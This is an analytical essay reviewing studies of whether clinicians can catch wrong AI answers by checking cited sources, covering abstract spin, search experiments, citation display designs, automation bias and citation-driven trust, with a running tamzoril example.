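Residents in the Connecticut survey were fairly realistic about their overall knowledge. Three-quarters said they didn't understand all the statistics they came across. They were less reliable judges of what they knew about particular topics. Although 88 per cent reported at least fair confidence about P values, only 62.8 per cent of that group interpreted one correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent of the less confident residents.

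Over the whole test, residents with above-average confidence scored 43.6 per cent and the others 39.3 per cent. The P value for this difference was 0.02, which doesn't meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Windish and colleagues set because they made many comparisons.

A small pilot study, *An evidence-based method for assessing the value of a search tool* (2018), had 42 residents and graduate nursing students look for a clinical guideline. The most confident were 13 people who scored 1 out of 3 for accuracy, but they were only slightly more confident than average, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. The participants' mistakes are more informative. 38 per cent didn't choose the most recent guideline, and 31 per cent chose one for the wrong patient population, which is close to the mistake that could harm the tamzoril patient.

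Residents who had studied biostatistics scored 45.2 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent for those who hadn't. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the gap shrank to 4.5 points. The gap was larger for residents with an advanced degree (9.2 points after adjustment), but even they got only half the questions right. Training may not explain all of these differences, because people who choose to study statistics may have been better at it to begin with.

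Windish and colleagues cite several systematic reviews, including a Cochrane review of teaching critical appraisal, as evidence that many journal clubs and courses have had only limited success. *The Online Health Information Needs of Family Physicians* (2020) concludes that teaching evidence-based medicine improves knowledge in the short term, but that there is little evidence it produces lasting gains or changes practice. Training is still worth having, but an AI company can't assume that users who once took a course can appraise the sources its tool cites.

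### Favourable wording in abstracts

Researchers use "spin" to mean wording that makes a result look better than it is. The final sentence of the tamzoril abstract is an example, because it omits the main outcome and emphasises the one secondary outcome that favoured the drug.

Spin is common. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 reports of heart trials whose main result wasn't statistically significant. Reviewers found spin in the conclusions of 48 per cent of the abstracts and 54 per cent of the full texts. A doctor who has access to the full text but reads only its conclusions may therefore be no better off than one who reads only the abstract.

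In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published an experiment on whether such wording misleads clinicians. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, they randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial abstract with or without spin. None of the trials had a statistically significant main result. The clinicians then rated several statements from 0 to 10.

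| Rating | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment would benefit patients | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| The trial was rigorous | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Interest in reading the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 |

Spin raised the rating for benefit by 0.71 points, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be tiny or substantial. Both averages were well below the middle of the scale, so the typical reader remained doubtful about the treatment. Readers also rated the trial as less rigorous when the abstract contained spin, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem but still rated the treatment as more beneficial.

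These clinicians were unusually well prepared, because Boutron's team had recruited trial authors, trial investigators and grant reviewers. Ordinary doctors might be easier to mislead, but another randomized trial, with primary care physicians, gives some reason for optimism. Overstated conclusions barely changed the physicians' ratings of the treatment's benefit (a difference of 0.07 points), and the physicians rated those conclusions as less valid. However, the abstracts in that trial reported the main results clearly.

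The difference may be due to what the abstracts leave out. Spin in the cancer abstracts could include incomplete results for the main outcome, or no indication of which outcome was the main one. A doctor can discount an enthusiastic last sentence if the disappointing numbers are just above it, as they are in the tamzoril abstract, but not if those numbers are missing. This explanation is tentative because few researchers have tested how spin affects readers. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reviewed 35 reports on spin in 2017, and only two had examined its effect on readers' interpretation.

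Spin is a particular problem for AI answers because the tool may repeat the abstract's overstated conclusion. A doctor who checks the answer against the abstract will then find that they match.

### Answers before and after searching

Several experiments have measured more directly how often clinicians or students reach the right answer after reading real articles, which tests of statistical knowledge can't show. Participants answered clinical questions from memory, searched for evidence, and then answered the same questions again.

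In *Factors associated with success in searching MEDLINE and applying evidence*, Hersh, Crabtree and colleagues (2002) tested 45 medical students and 21 nurse practitioner students. After searching, the medical students' share of correct answers rose from 32.3 to 51.6 per cent, while the nurse practitioner students' share rose only from 31.7 to 34.7 per cent. Both groups were about equally good at finding relevant articles, but success at finding them was not associated with answering correctly. Having the right article was apparently not enough, so a citation alone may not let users verify an AI answer.

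Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling reported a larger improvement in *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?* (2005). They gave 75 Australian doctors and senior nurses eight cases and a search system that covered six sources, including PubMed. One question was whether a child with normal hearing should have tubes inserted in the eardrums (the answer, based on the evidence, was no). The participants had an average of 17 years' clinical experience, according to *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, another paper on the experiment. The share of correct answers rose from 29 per cent before searching to 50 per cent after. The professional groups differed in accuracy when they answered from memory, but did about equally well after searching.

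In an experiment by McKibbon and Fridsma (2006), 23 primary care physicians looked up two questions each, using any electronic resources they liked. Preddie (2008), in *Clinician‐selected Electronic Information Resources do not Guarantee Accuracy*, reports that the physicians had 18 of the 46 answers right before searching and 19 afterwards. They corrected six wrong answers but changed five right ones to wrong ones. Many of the physicians took part in a programme in which clinicians rate published research, so they probably knew more about evidence than most of their colleagues.

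In a later, larger experiment, McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013, *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*) gave about 110 primary care physicians 14 yes-or-no questions about treatment. Most of the physicians then searched PubMed for answers to four of the questions, two they had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly, without knowing which were which.

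| Experiment | Answers | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh and colleagues | 324 | 104 | 150 | about 80 | about 34 |
| Westbrook | 600 | 174 | 298 | 33% | 7% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma | 46 | 18 | 19 | 6 | 5 |
| McKibbon and colleagues | 440 | 222 | 265 | 84 | 41 |

Two rows need explanation. McKibbon and colleagues report that in two experiments by Hersh's group, 4.5 and 10.5 per cent of answers went from right to wrong, but they don't make clear which figure belongs to which experiment. Only 10.5 per cent matches a whole number of the 324 answers in the 2002 experiment (34). If that is the right figure, about 80 answers must have gone from wrong to right. The percentages for Westbrook's experiment probably leave out some of the 600 answers, because they imply a gain of 26 points and the actual gain was 21.

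In all four experiments, searching changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The ratio ranged from nearly five to one in Westbrook's experiment to almost even in McKibbon and Fridsma's. But in a small dental study, *Investigating the role of internet-based educational application in the dental sciences* (2023), clinicians and students corrected 12.8 per cent of their answers and changed 30.5 per cent to wrong ones.

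Some of the changes in these experiments must be due to guessing. McKibbon and colleagues also had their physicians answer the other ten questions twice without searching in between, and 4.0 per cent of those answers went from right to wrong, or about 6 per cent of the answers that were right at first. When the physicians searched, they abandoned 18 per cent of their right answers, so searching seems to have misled them in a fair number of cases.

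In the study by McKibbon and colleagues, each physician picked the three most useful results from the first 20 and could read their abstracts. An original study counted as having strong methods if it assigned patients at random, reported outcomes for at least 80 per cent of them, and used an analysis that suited its design. Only 103 of the 218 original studies they picked met this standard, as did 84 of the 248 reviews, which had to meet further criteria. Half of the searches went through a filter designed to return randomized trials, but the articles picked from those searches were hardly any better. The physicians may still sometimes have had nothing better to choose from.

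The tamzoril trial could meet this standard for strong methods, because 200 of its 240 patients (83 per cent) stayed to the end. The doctor would still have to notice that the patients who left came mostly from one group.

### What the experiments imply for AI answers

Most doctors have less time than the people in these experiments. McKibbon and Fridsma's physicians spent an average of 13 minutes on their two questions. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues gave 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, three, six or nine minutes to search for each answer. When participants felt they had plenty of time, the share of correct answers rose from 36.1 to 64.7 per cent. When they felt they had too little, it rose only from 30.7 to 41.0 per cent, and they abandoned right answers more often.

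This comparison uses self-reported time pressure, so some of the difference may come from hard questions, which can both make people feel rushed and lead to wrong answers. But even the shortest time limit was three times as long as the median search by the family doctors in Iowa.

An AI citation should make the task easier, because it takes the doctor straight to a source and often to a specific claim. The experiments combined searching with judging, and some of the errors must have come from poor searches. But a doctor who opens one citation sees only the article the tool selected, and misses the chance to notice disagreements among the several articles a search would show.

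Reading sources could make a good AI tool less useful. In the 2013 experiment, physicians abandoned 18 per cent of their right answers and corrected 39 per cent of their wrong ones. If doctors did the same with 1,000 AI answers, of which 900 were right, they would abandon about 166 right answers and correct about 39 wrong ones, leaving roughly 770 right. At these rates, checking reduces the number of right answers whenever more than about 68 per cent are right to begin with.

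I wouldn't treat this calculation as a forecast, because the physicians were reconsidering their own answers after a search, whereas a doctor who opens a single source that agrees with the AI has little reason to reject its answer. But the calculation does show that the value of checking depends on the reader's judgment as well as on the source. A reader needs better judgment to improve on a more accurate tool.

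### Which checks clinicians can do well

Any clinician can check whether a source exists, and appraisal skill makes no difference to that.

Most doctors should also be able to check whether a source supports a simple claim. To confirm that an article gives a dose of 100 mg twice a day, a doctor has to find the number and read the sentence around it, which doesn't require the understanding of confidence intervals that the residents lacked. This is the strongest reason not to conclude from the statistics tests that citations are useless to doctors, particularly since drug doses are among the things they most often look up.

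Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder when the claim is about whether a treatment works, because it requires some of the statistical knowledge needed to appraise the study. For example, a doctor who reads that tamzoril "reduces pain" has to know that a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8 doesn't establish this.

Few ordinary clinicians are likely to judge a trial's quality reliably from an abstract in a few minutes. Residents did badly on the relevant statistics, spin shifted the ratings of people who run trials themselves, and physicians with an interest in research picked many articles with weak methods. *The Online Health Information Needs of Family Physicians* lists appraisal among the barriers that keep family doctors from getting information, and reports that they want concise secondary sources. A doctor who wants to know how good the evidence is would usually do better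 to check a pre-appraised reference than to appraise the cited trial alone. However, in McKibbon and Fridsma's experiment, physicians who used UpToDate, one such reference, were more likely to end up with wrong answers than those who used Google, though 46 questions are far too few to rank the two.

Clinicians have the clearest advantage over the tool in checking whether the evidence fits the patient. The doctor can examine the woman with shingles pain, ask what other medicines she takes, and look up her kidney function. If the article states plainly that the investigators excluded people with poor kidney function, the doctor can compare that rule with her chart without any statistics. Clinicians can do this check well when they have the full text and know which detail to look for.

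## Whether checking catches wrong answers, and which displays help

The last premise is that users change which answers they accept based on what they find in a source. In an experiment with lay readers, people who compared AI answers with the original article caught about three-quarters of the wrong ones, while people who read an AI-written explanation caught about two-fifths. In a harder, clinical task, physicians who judged cited passages often switched from correct answers to wrong ones. Nobody appears to have run a trial that would settle the question for clinicians.

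### Article, passages or explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 American adults online and asked them to check AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. One article described how researchers protected the capercaillie, a large grouse, by putting out food for its predators. For each article, participants saw five answers, which covered the study's location, the digital technology the researchers used, the threat to the animal, the main finding, and the researchers' recommendations. They marked each of the 15 answers correct or incorrect.

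The AI model answered every question correctly, so the team had to create the errors. They asked the same model for plausible but wrong answers and edited these to match the right ones in format and detail. For example, according to the capercaillie article, feeding the predators cut nest predation from 53 to 22 per cent, while the wrong answer was that it raised breeding success by 35 per cent. On average, 30 per cent of the answers that participants saw were wrong.

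The team randomly assigned 54 people to each of three kinds of help. The first group could open and search the whole article. The second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer. The third read an explanation written by an AI model.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
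| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of error detection when most answers are right, because someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70 per cent.

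The last two rows of the table follow from the rows above them. A group's accuracy is made up of the right answers it accepted and the wrong answers it caught. Its acceptance rate is made up of the same right answers and the wrong answers it missed. If h is the share of wrong answers caught, subtracting one from the other removes the right answers:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3h − 0.3(1 − h) = 0.6h − 0.3

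For the explanation group, 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so h is 0.243 ÷ 0.6, or about 41 per cent. In every 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, this group caught 12 errors and missed 18, while the article group missed 8 and the passages group missed 6. The explanation group recovered most of the accuracy it lost by missing errors, because it rejected only about one right answer in every 100 it judged, compared with 6 in the article group and 11 in the passages group.

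These figures are approximate because 30 per cent was an average. But when Irons and colleagues analysed the wrong answers separately, they also found that the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups.

A doctor who doubts a correct dose loses a few minutes checking another reference, but one who accepts a wrong dose can injure a patient. Overall accuracy counts both mistakes equally, and it becomes more misleading as tools improve. If only 5 per cent of answers were wrong and each group still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, accuracy would be 95 per cent with explanations, 90 per cent with the article and 84 per cent with passages. A company that chose a display by overall accuracy would therefore choose explanations, even though that group would miss about 30 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 answers, compared with 13 with the article and 10 with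 passages.

The study's design may have made the explanations unusually misleading. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, although for some wrong answers it explained why they were wrong instead. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so many of them probably mistook a one-sided defence for an independent review. The researchers suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against the answer, which may reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

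### A study of people who looked

The results cover only people who used the help they were given. In the article group, the team discarded a participant's answers about any article the participant hadn't opened. In the other two groups, they discarded the answers if the participant had opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five. They also discarded any set of answers finished in under 30 seconds, and replaced participants who had two or more sets discarded.

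This makes the comparison of the displays fair, but it means that 74 per cent is the catch rate among people who had already opened the source, not a measure of how many would open it. If users opened the source of one wrong answer in ten and caught errors at this rate, they would catch about 7 of every 100 wrong answers by reading sources. The participants also knew they were supposed to find errors, whereas a doctor who asks for a starting dose is trying to treat a patient.

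The earlier time budget used 45.8 seconds per check, which is probably too low for a doctor. Participants checked five answers against one article, so by the second answer they knew roughly where to look. A doctor who opens a different source for each claim has to start again each time. The average also leaves out the answers that participants misjudged, and the articles were written for the general public.

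### Finding the evidence and judging it

Irons and colleagues explain their results with older research on automation. People usually do better when a machine gathers information for them, but when it also recommends a decision, they tend to stop engaging with the material and become worse at noticing the machine's errors.

The passages saved readers about 13 seconds per answer by removing the need to search, but readers still had to compare each passage with the answer. The explanation saved another 8 seconds by making that comparison for them, which is the step that catches errors. A tool makes checking easier when it fetches the relevant passage, but gives people a reason not to check if it supplies a verdict. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, users defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. Easier checking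 might therefore reduce overreliance as well as save time.

A quoted passage has this advantage only if software copies it directly from the source, as the search program did here. If a language model writes the "quotation", it can drop a qualifier just as it can in the answer, and the reader would be comparing two pieces of AI text.

Passages also have a drawback, because three paragraphs can omit something that matters. For short answers, such as the location of a study, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, readers with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than those with passages, though that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.08 after correction for multiple comparisons). The passages group rejected more of these longer answers, perhaps because people said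 no when they couldn't find enough support in three paragraphs. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, people who worked from retrieved passages were faster but missed more key information.

The tamzoril case shows how a search for supporting text can miss important context. A program that looks for shared words would match the recommendation of 100 mg twice a day with the paragraph that reports the dose and its results. The line that matters most for this patient is in the methods section, and excludes people with "creatinine clearance below 60 ml/min", a measure of kidney function. The program would probably not show that line, because it shares almost no words with the recommendation.

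Highlighting has the same weakness if the tool highlights only the sentences that match its answer. A tool could reduce the problem by always showing the study design and exclusion criteria next to a quoted result. That would add only two or three lines, though a doctor in a hurry might skip them.

### Links that users can ignore

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) let people decide whether to open a source. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The team used only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

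Theta was wrong half the time, and participants didn't know this. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer only | Links | Explanation | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
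| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Participants who saw links agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, while explanations increased agreement with both. The result for links is the best evidence so far that sources can reduce overreliance, because the researchers controlled who saw them.

Most AI tools provide an explanation with their sources, so the last two columns are the relevant comparison. Links had a smaller effect there, cutting agreement with wrong answers by about 6 points, and more than three-quarters of participants still accepted the wrong answers.

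Participants opened at least one link in 318 of the 1,232 cases where they could, or 26 per cent. Of the participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2 per cent if they hadn't. After opening a link, they still accepted the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, even though the sources were good. They also spent about a minute longer on questions where they opened a link.

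Participants chose when to open links, so part of the 13-point gap may arise because those who opened them were more careful or more doubtful. Links also seem to have helped participants who didn't open them. When Theta was wrong, participants without links answered correctly 19.5 per cent of the time, about 5 points less often than participants who had links but didn't open them. The web addresses may have contained hints, or the links may have prompted some people to think again. If the two groups were otherwise similar, cases in which participants didn't open a link account for about 45 per cent of the links' total benefit.

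Participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues probably caught wrong answers much more often because their task was easier. They compared an answer with a text that was certain to contain the information. Participants who opened Theta's links had to find the relevant fact on an ordinary web page, and the wrong answers to their questions seemed natural. A doctor who follows a link to a long journal article faces a task closer to that of the participants who opened Theta's links.

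Participants could have spotted some errors without opening a source. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with the answers in these three cases 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Showing the figures behind a claim therefore seems to help, but participants still usually overlooked the contradiction. The comparison also rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

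### Hover cards, footers and sidebars

Where a tool puts its sources changes what people look at. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write short essays on policy questions, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. Participants used a chatbot that cited web sources and had to cite at least four of them.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. A collapsible list stayed closed until the user clicked a button. A hover card appeared when the cursor rested on a citation. A footer showed all the sources below each answer, and an aligned sidebar placed each source level with the sentence that cited it. The figures below are averages per person for the whole session.

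| Display | Hovers over source cards | Sources opened | Time spent reading them | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| Hover card | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| Footer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Aligned sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

In every group, people cited more sources than they opened. People in the hover-card group opened an average of 1.2 sources but cited 5.4, so as a group they cited at least three-quarters of their sources without opening them. They may have found the card sufficient, since it showed a title, a website and a short extract. People with the collapsible list opened the most sources, but this may be because they had to click to see any details.

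An AI model graded the essays for critical thinking. As the chatbot provided more citations, scores rose in the sidebar group but stayed flat or fell in most of the others. With few citations, sidebar users scored lower than those with the collapsible list. The published estimates imply that the sidebar lowers scores by 0.36 points relative to the list, but that each citation offsets 0.02 points of that difference. Scores would therefore be equal at about 18 citations per conversation, though rounding in the estimates means the number could be between 14 and 24. OpenEvidence's long reference lists might therefore suit a sidebar.

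However, He and Liu controlled the display but not the number of citations, so the apparent benefit could come from differences in what people asked. The essay scores also don't measure how well each display exposes errors. A person could combine six sources into a well-argued essay without noticing that the chatbot had misreported one of them, and the researchers planted no errors for participants to find.

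### Physicians who rated the citations

The closest experiment with doctors is reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 46 physicians who treat skin conditions 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system built for the study, with the passages it cited and the relevant sentences highlighted. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

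The team used an AI model to choose the highlights, but didn't show it which answer CORA had picked, so that it couldn't highlight only sentences that supported that answer. They also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that physicians would judge the text rather than its publisher's reputation.

Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The paper reports enough counts to separate the decisions by whether CORA was right.

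| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right before seeing CORA | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians did worse after reading its answer and the cited passages than they had alone. All 31 who finished with the right answer had started with it. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong at the start, the physician never ended up with the right answer. The passages came from CORA's own search, which may have missed text that would have helped.

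Physicians' judgments about whether the passages supported CORA's answer were strongly associated with whether they kept their own. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Perceived support was helpful when the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. Physicians then adopted the correct answer in 93 of 121 cases with perceived support and in 17 of 50 without it.

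Physicians therefore seem to have acted on what they found, as the last premise requires. They went wrong one step earlier, when they took a passage about the right disease or drug as support for the wrong answer. This is more worrying than a failure to click, because the researchers had already dealt with the problems of time, access and willingness to read.

The evidence for this is still limited. With only 23 cases, the share of physicians who kept a right answer against apparent support could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 per cent. The researchers also measured perceived support instead of controlling it. A physician who was already having doubts may have read CORA's passages more generously, in which case the doubts explain both the rating and the change of answer. An outdated guideline can support a wrong answer, so Chanda and colleagues go too far when they argue that no source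 could truly have done so.

No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed to the gains or losses. Accepting every CORA answer would have given 87.5 per cent accuracy, higher than the physicians achieved by checking. This fits the earlier calculation about searching.

Physicians in this study recorded their own answer first, which may have made them less likely to defer to the AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. A doctor who asks an AI tool for an unfamiliar dose usually has no answer in mind beforehand.

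### Wrong advice without citations

Most research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, has tested advice given without sources. Chanda and colleagues make this point about the earlier clinical studies, including a trial of physicians trained in AI.

That trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. For half the physicians, the investigators put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

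Physicians with the flawed recommendations listed the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 points (confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). These averages include the three cases where the recommendations had no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted figures imply that errors lowered accuracy on the other three by about 29 points, to roughly 62 per cent.

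NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the physicians used the AI, although they didn't have to. They also had other references to check it against. The trial can't show whether a link next to each recommendation would have made them more likely to check. It also doesn't show that the training was useless, because everyone in both groups had received it.

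Doctors can follow wrong advice even when they have the evidence in front of them and don't need to open a source. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a screen, with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system.

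In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomized trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. The trial varied the explanations rather than the citations, so it fits with the poor results of the explanation group in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

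Junior clinicians also missed most of the errors in a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports that they detected 15.8 per cent of the false statements in medical text written by GPT-4o, and that 13 per cent of the clinicians found none. Detection didn't improve when the clinical stakes were higher. That weakens the argument that doctors can safely check only what matters most, because they may be no better at noticing errors there. Ashoo doesn't say whether the text had citations, so the study can't count as evidence for or against them.

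Interviews suggest that many physicians check AI answers mainly against what they already know. In *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians tried ChatGPT-4 on mock cases and described filtering its output through their own knowledge and experience. This is a reasonable way to discard irrelevant suggestions, but it has the same limits as checking only surprising answers.

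Deference may be weaker in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. The doctors apparently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But similar notes don't show that doctors caught its mistakes, and a chatbot that supports referrals does a different job from one that answers questions about doses.

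### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have planted errors in some AI answers and randomly assigned clinicians to see the answers with or without citations. Kim and colleagues did this with lay people and trivia questions. Chanda and colleagues gave citations to every physician, and the investigators in Pakistan gave physicians no citations.

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of answers and the quality of their citations separately. Physicians would see right and wrong answers, each with evidence that supports the answer, contradicts it, or only matches its topic, or with no evidence at all. This would show whether apparent support causes physicians to accept wrong answers, and whether a good source causes physicians to reject them.

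To test the claim that citations protect busy users, the trial would also have to let physicians ignore the sources. Requiring everyone to read them would show only how much citations help people who check. The investigators could set a realistic time limit, record which sources each physician opened, and plant errors that a source can expose, such as a dose from a study that excluded patients with poor kidney function.

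Such a trial would have to be larger than the existing ones. If citations raised the share of wrong answers caught from 35 to 50 per cent, investigators would need about 170 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The CORA experiment had 92 judgments of wrong answers in total. In practice, investigators would need more than 170 per group, because each physician would make several judgments.

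According to a trial registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, investigators at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts planned to enrol about 20 medical residents in a study of OpenEvidence and finish in September 2026. Each resident asks the tool a question from their own practice, writes down a conclusion, consults a standard reference such as UpToDate, and records whether the conclusion changed. The study could show how often a second look changes a real decision. But it has no comparison group, because every resident must check, and residents compare the answer with a separate reference instead of the sources OpenEvidence cited.

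## How citations change trust when the source stays unopened

Readers may also trust an answer more just because it has a citation, even if they never open it, much as a framed diploma reassures patients who never check it with the university. If this rival explanation is right, citations would raise trust even if none of the links worked.

The account is compatible with some people checking sources, but it predicts that when a source stays unopened, a worthless citation raises trust about as much as a good one. Experiments with lay readers mostly fit this prediction, though the rise in trust is small. Whether the added trust is mistaken depends on how often wrong answers have citations.

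### Random links on real answers

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people recruited online each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the team cut longer ones to three sentences. The team randomly assigned participants to see answers with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the cursor rested on it. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

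The model wrote its answers without using any of the cited pages. The team then put each answer into Google and attached the top results as the "valid" citations. For some participants, the team replaced these with links from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might have cited a page about mortgages.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Five citations gave a careful reader more to check than one did, but the difference in trust between one and five could easily be due to chance.

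Ding and colleagues found that, after adjustment for demographics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Subtracting one figure from the other leaves a gain of only 0.13 points for random citations, while the unadjusted averages imply about 0.26. The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. Because people who give one high rating tend to give others, the real margin of error is wider than the published one, and a gain of either size could be due to chance.

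The gap between valid and random citations is odd, because the two looked identical until someone hovered over them. Participants hovered on 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10 per cent. When they hovered over a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. A drop of 0.6 points on a tenth of the answers would lower the overall average by 0.06, about a fifth of the gap. The rest may well come from chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones. The experiment is therefore consistent with the prediction that good and bad citations have the same effect on people who don't check them.

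### Why people who check trust less

Ding and colleagues drew on the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, which suggests that trust is a kind of "anti-monitoring". A customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car and goes home, while one who doesn't may stay to watch. On this view, being able to check an AI answer reassures people, but those who actually check have some doubt. The team also invoked social proof, the tendency to believe or do something because others seem to endorse it. A link can look like an endorsement from whoever runs the linked website.

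As the theory predicts, participants who hovered over citations gave lower trust ratings. But this doesn't show that hovering lowered their trust. Doubt may have led them to hover, or they may have hovered out of curiosity, seen an irrelevant address, and then lost trust. A vague answer could also have caused both the hovering and the low rating. Participants gave their ratings after they had the chance to hover, so the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right. To separate them, researchers would have to ask a randomly chosen group to check the citations.

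In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated the quality of each answer's justification from 1 to 7. The answers came from a fictional AI system called Theta. When Theta was right, participants who opened a link gave slightly lower ratings than those who didn't (5.04 against 5.29). When Theta was wrong, the gap was about three times as large (4.08 against 4.87). Participants opened links about equally often in both cases, so prior doubt probably doesn't explain the difference. Some people seem to have lost trust because of what they read, as they should when a source contradicts an answer.

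If the anti-monitoring theory is right, however, companies that offer citations as a reason for trust have a problem, because their users will check the answers less as they trust them more.

### Broken and irrelevant links

A much larger experiment tested bad links directly. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults nine AI summaries from Google, on topics from gun control to adult vaccines. Some participants saw the summaries without references, and others saw the same text with clickable links. They rated each summary on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

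Links raised trust by 0.09 points, or 1.5 per cent of the scale's range, and willingness to share the summary with a friend by 0.12 points.

The researchers also tested bad links. Each participant in the group with links saw one bad link in each of three summaries, chosen at random from a set of seven. The bad link was broken in five of the seven summaries and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. A bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

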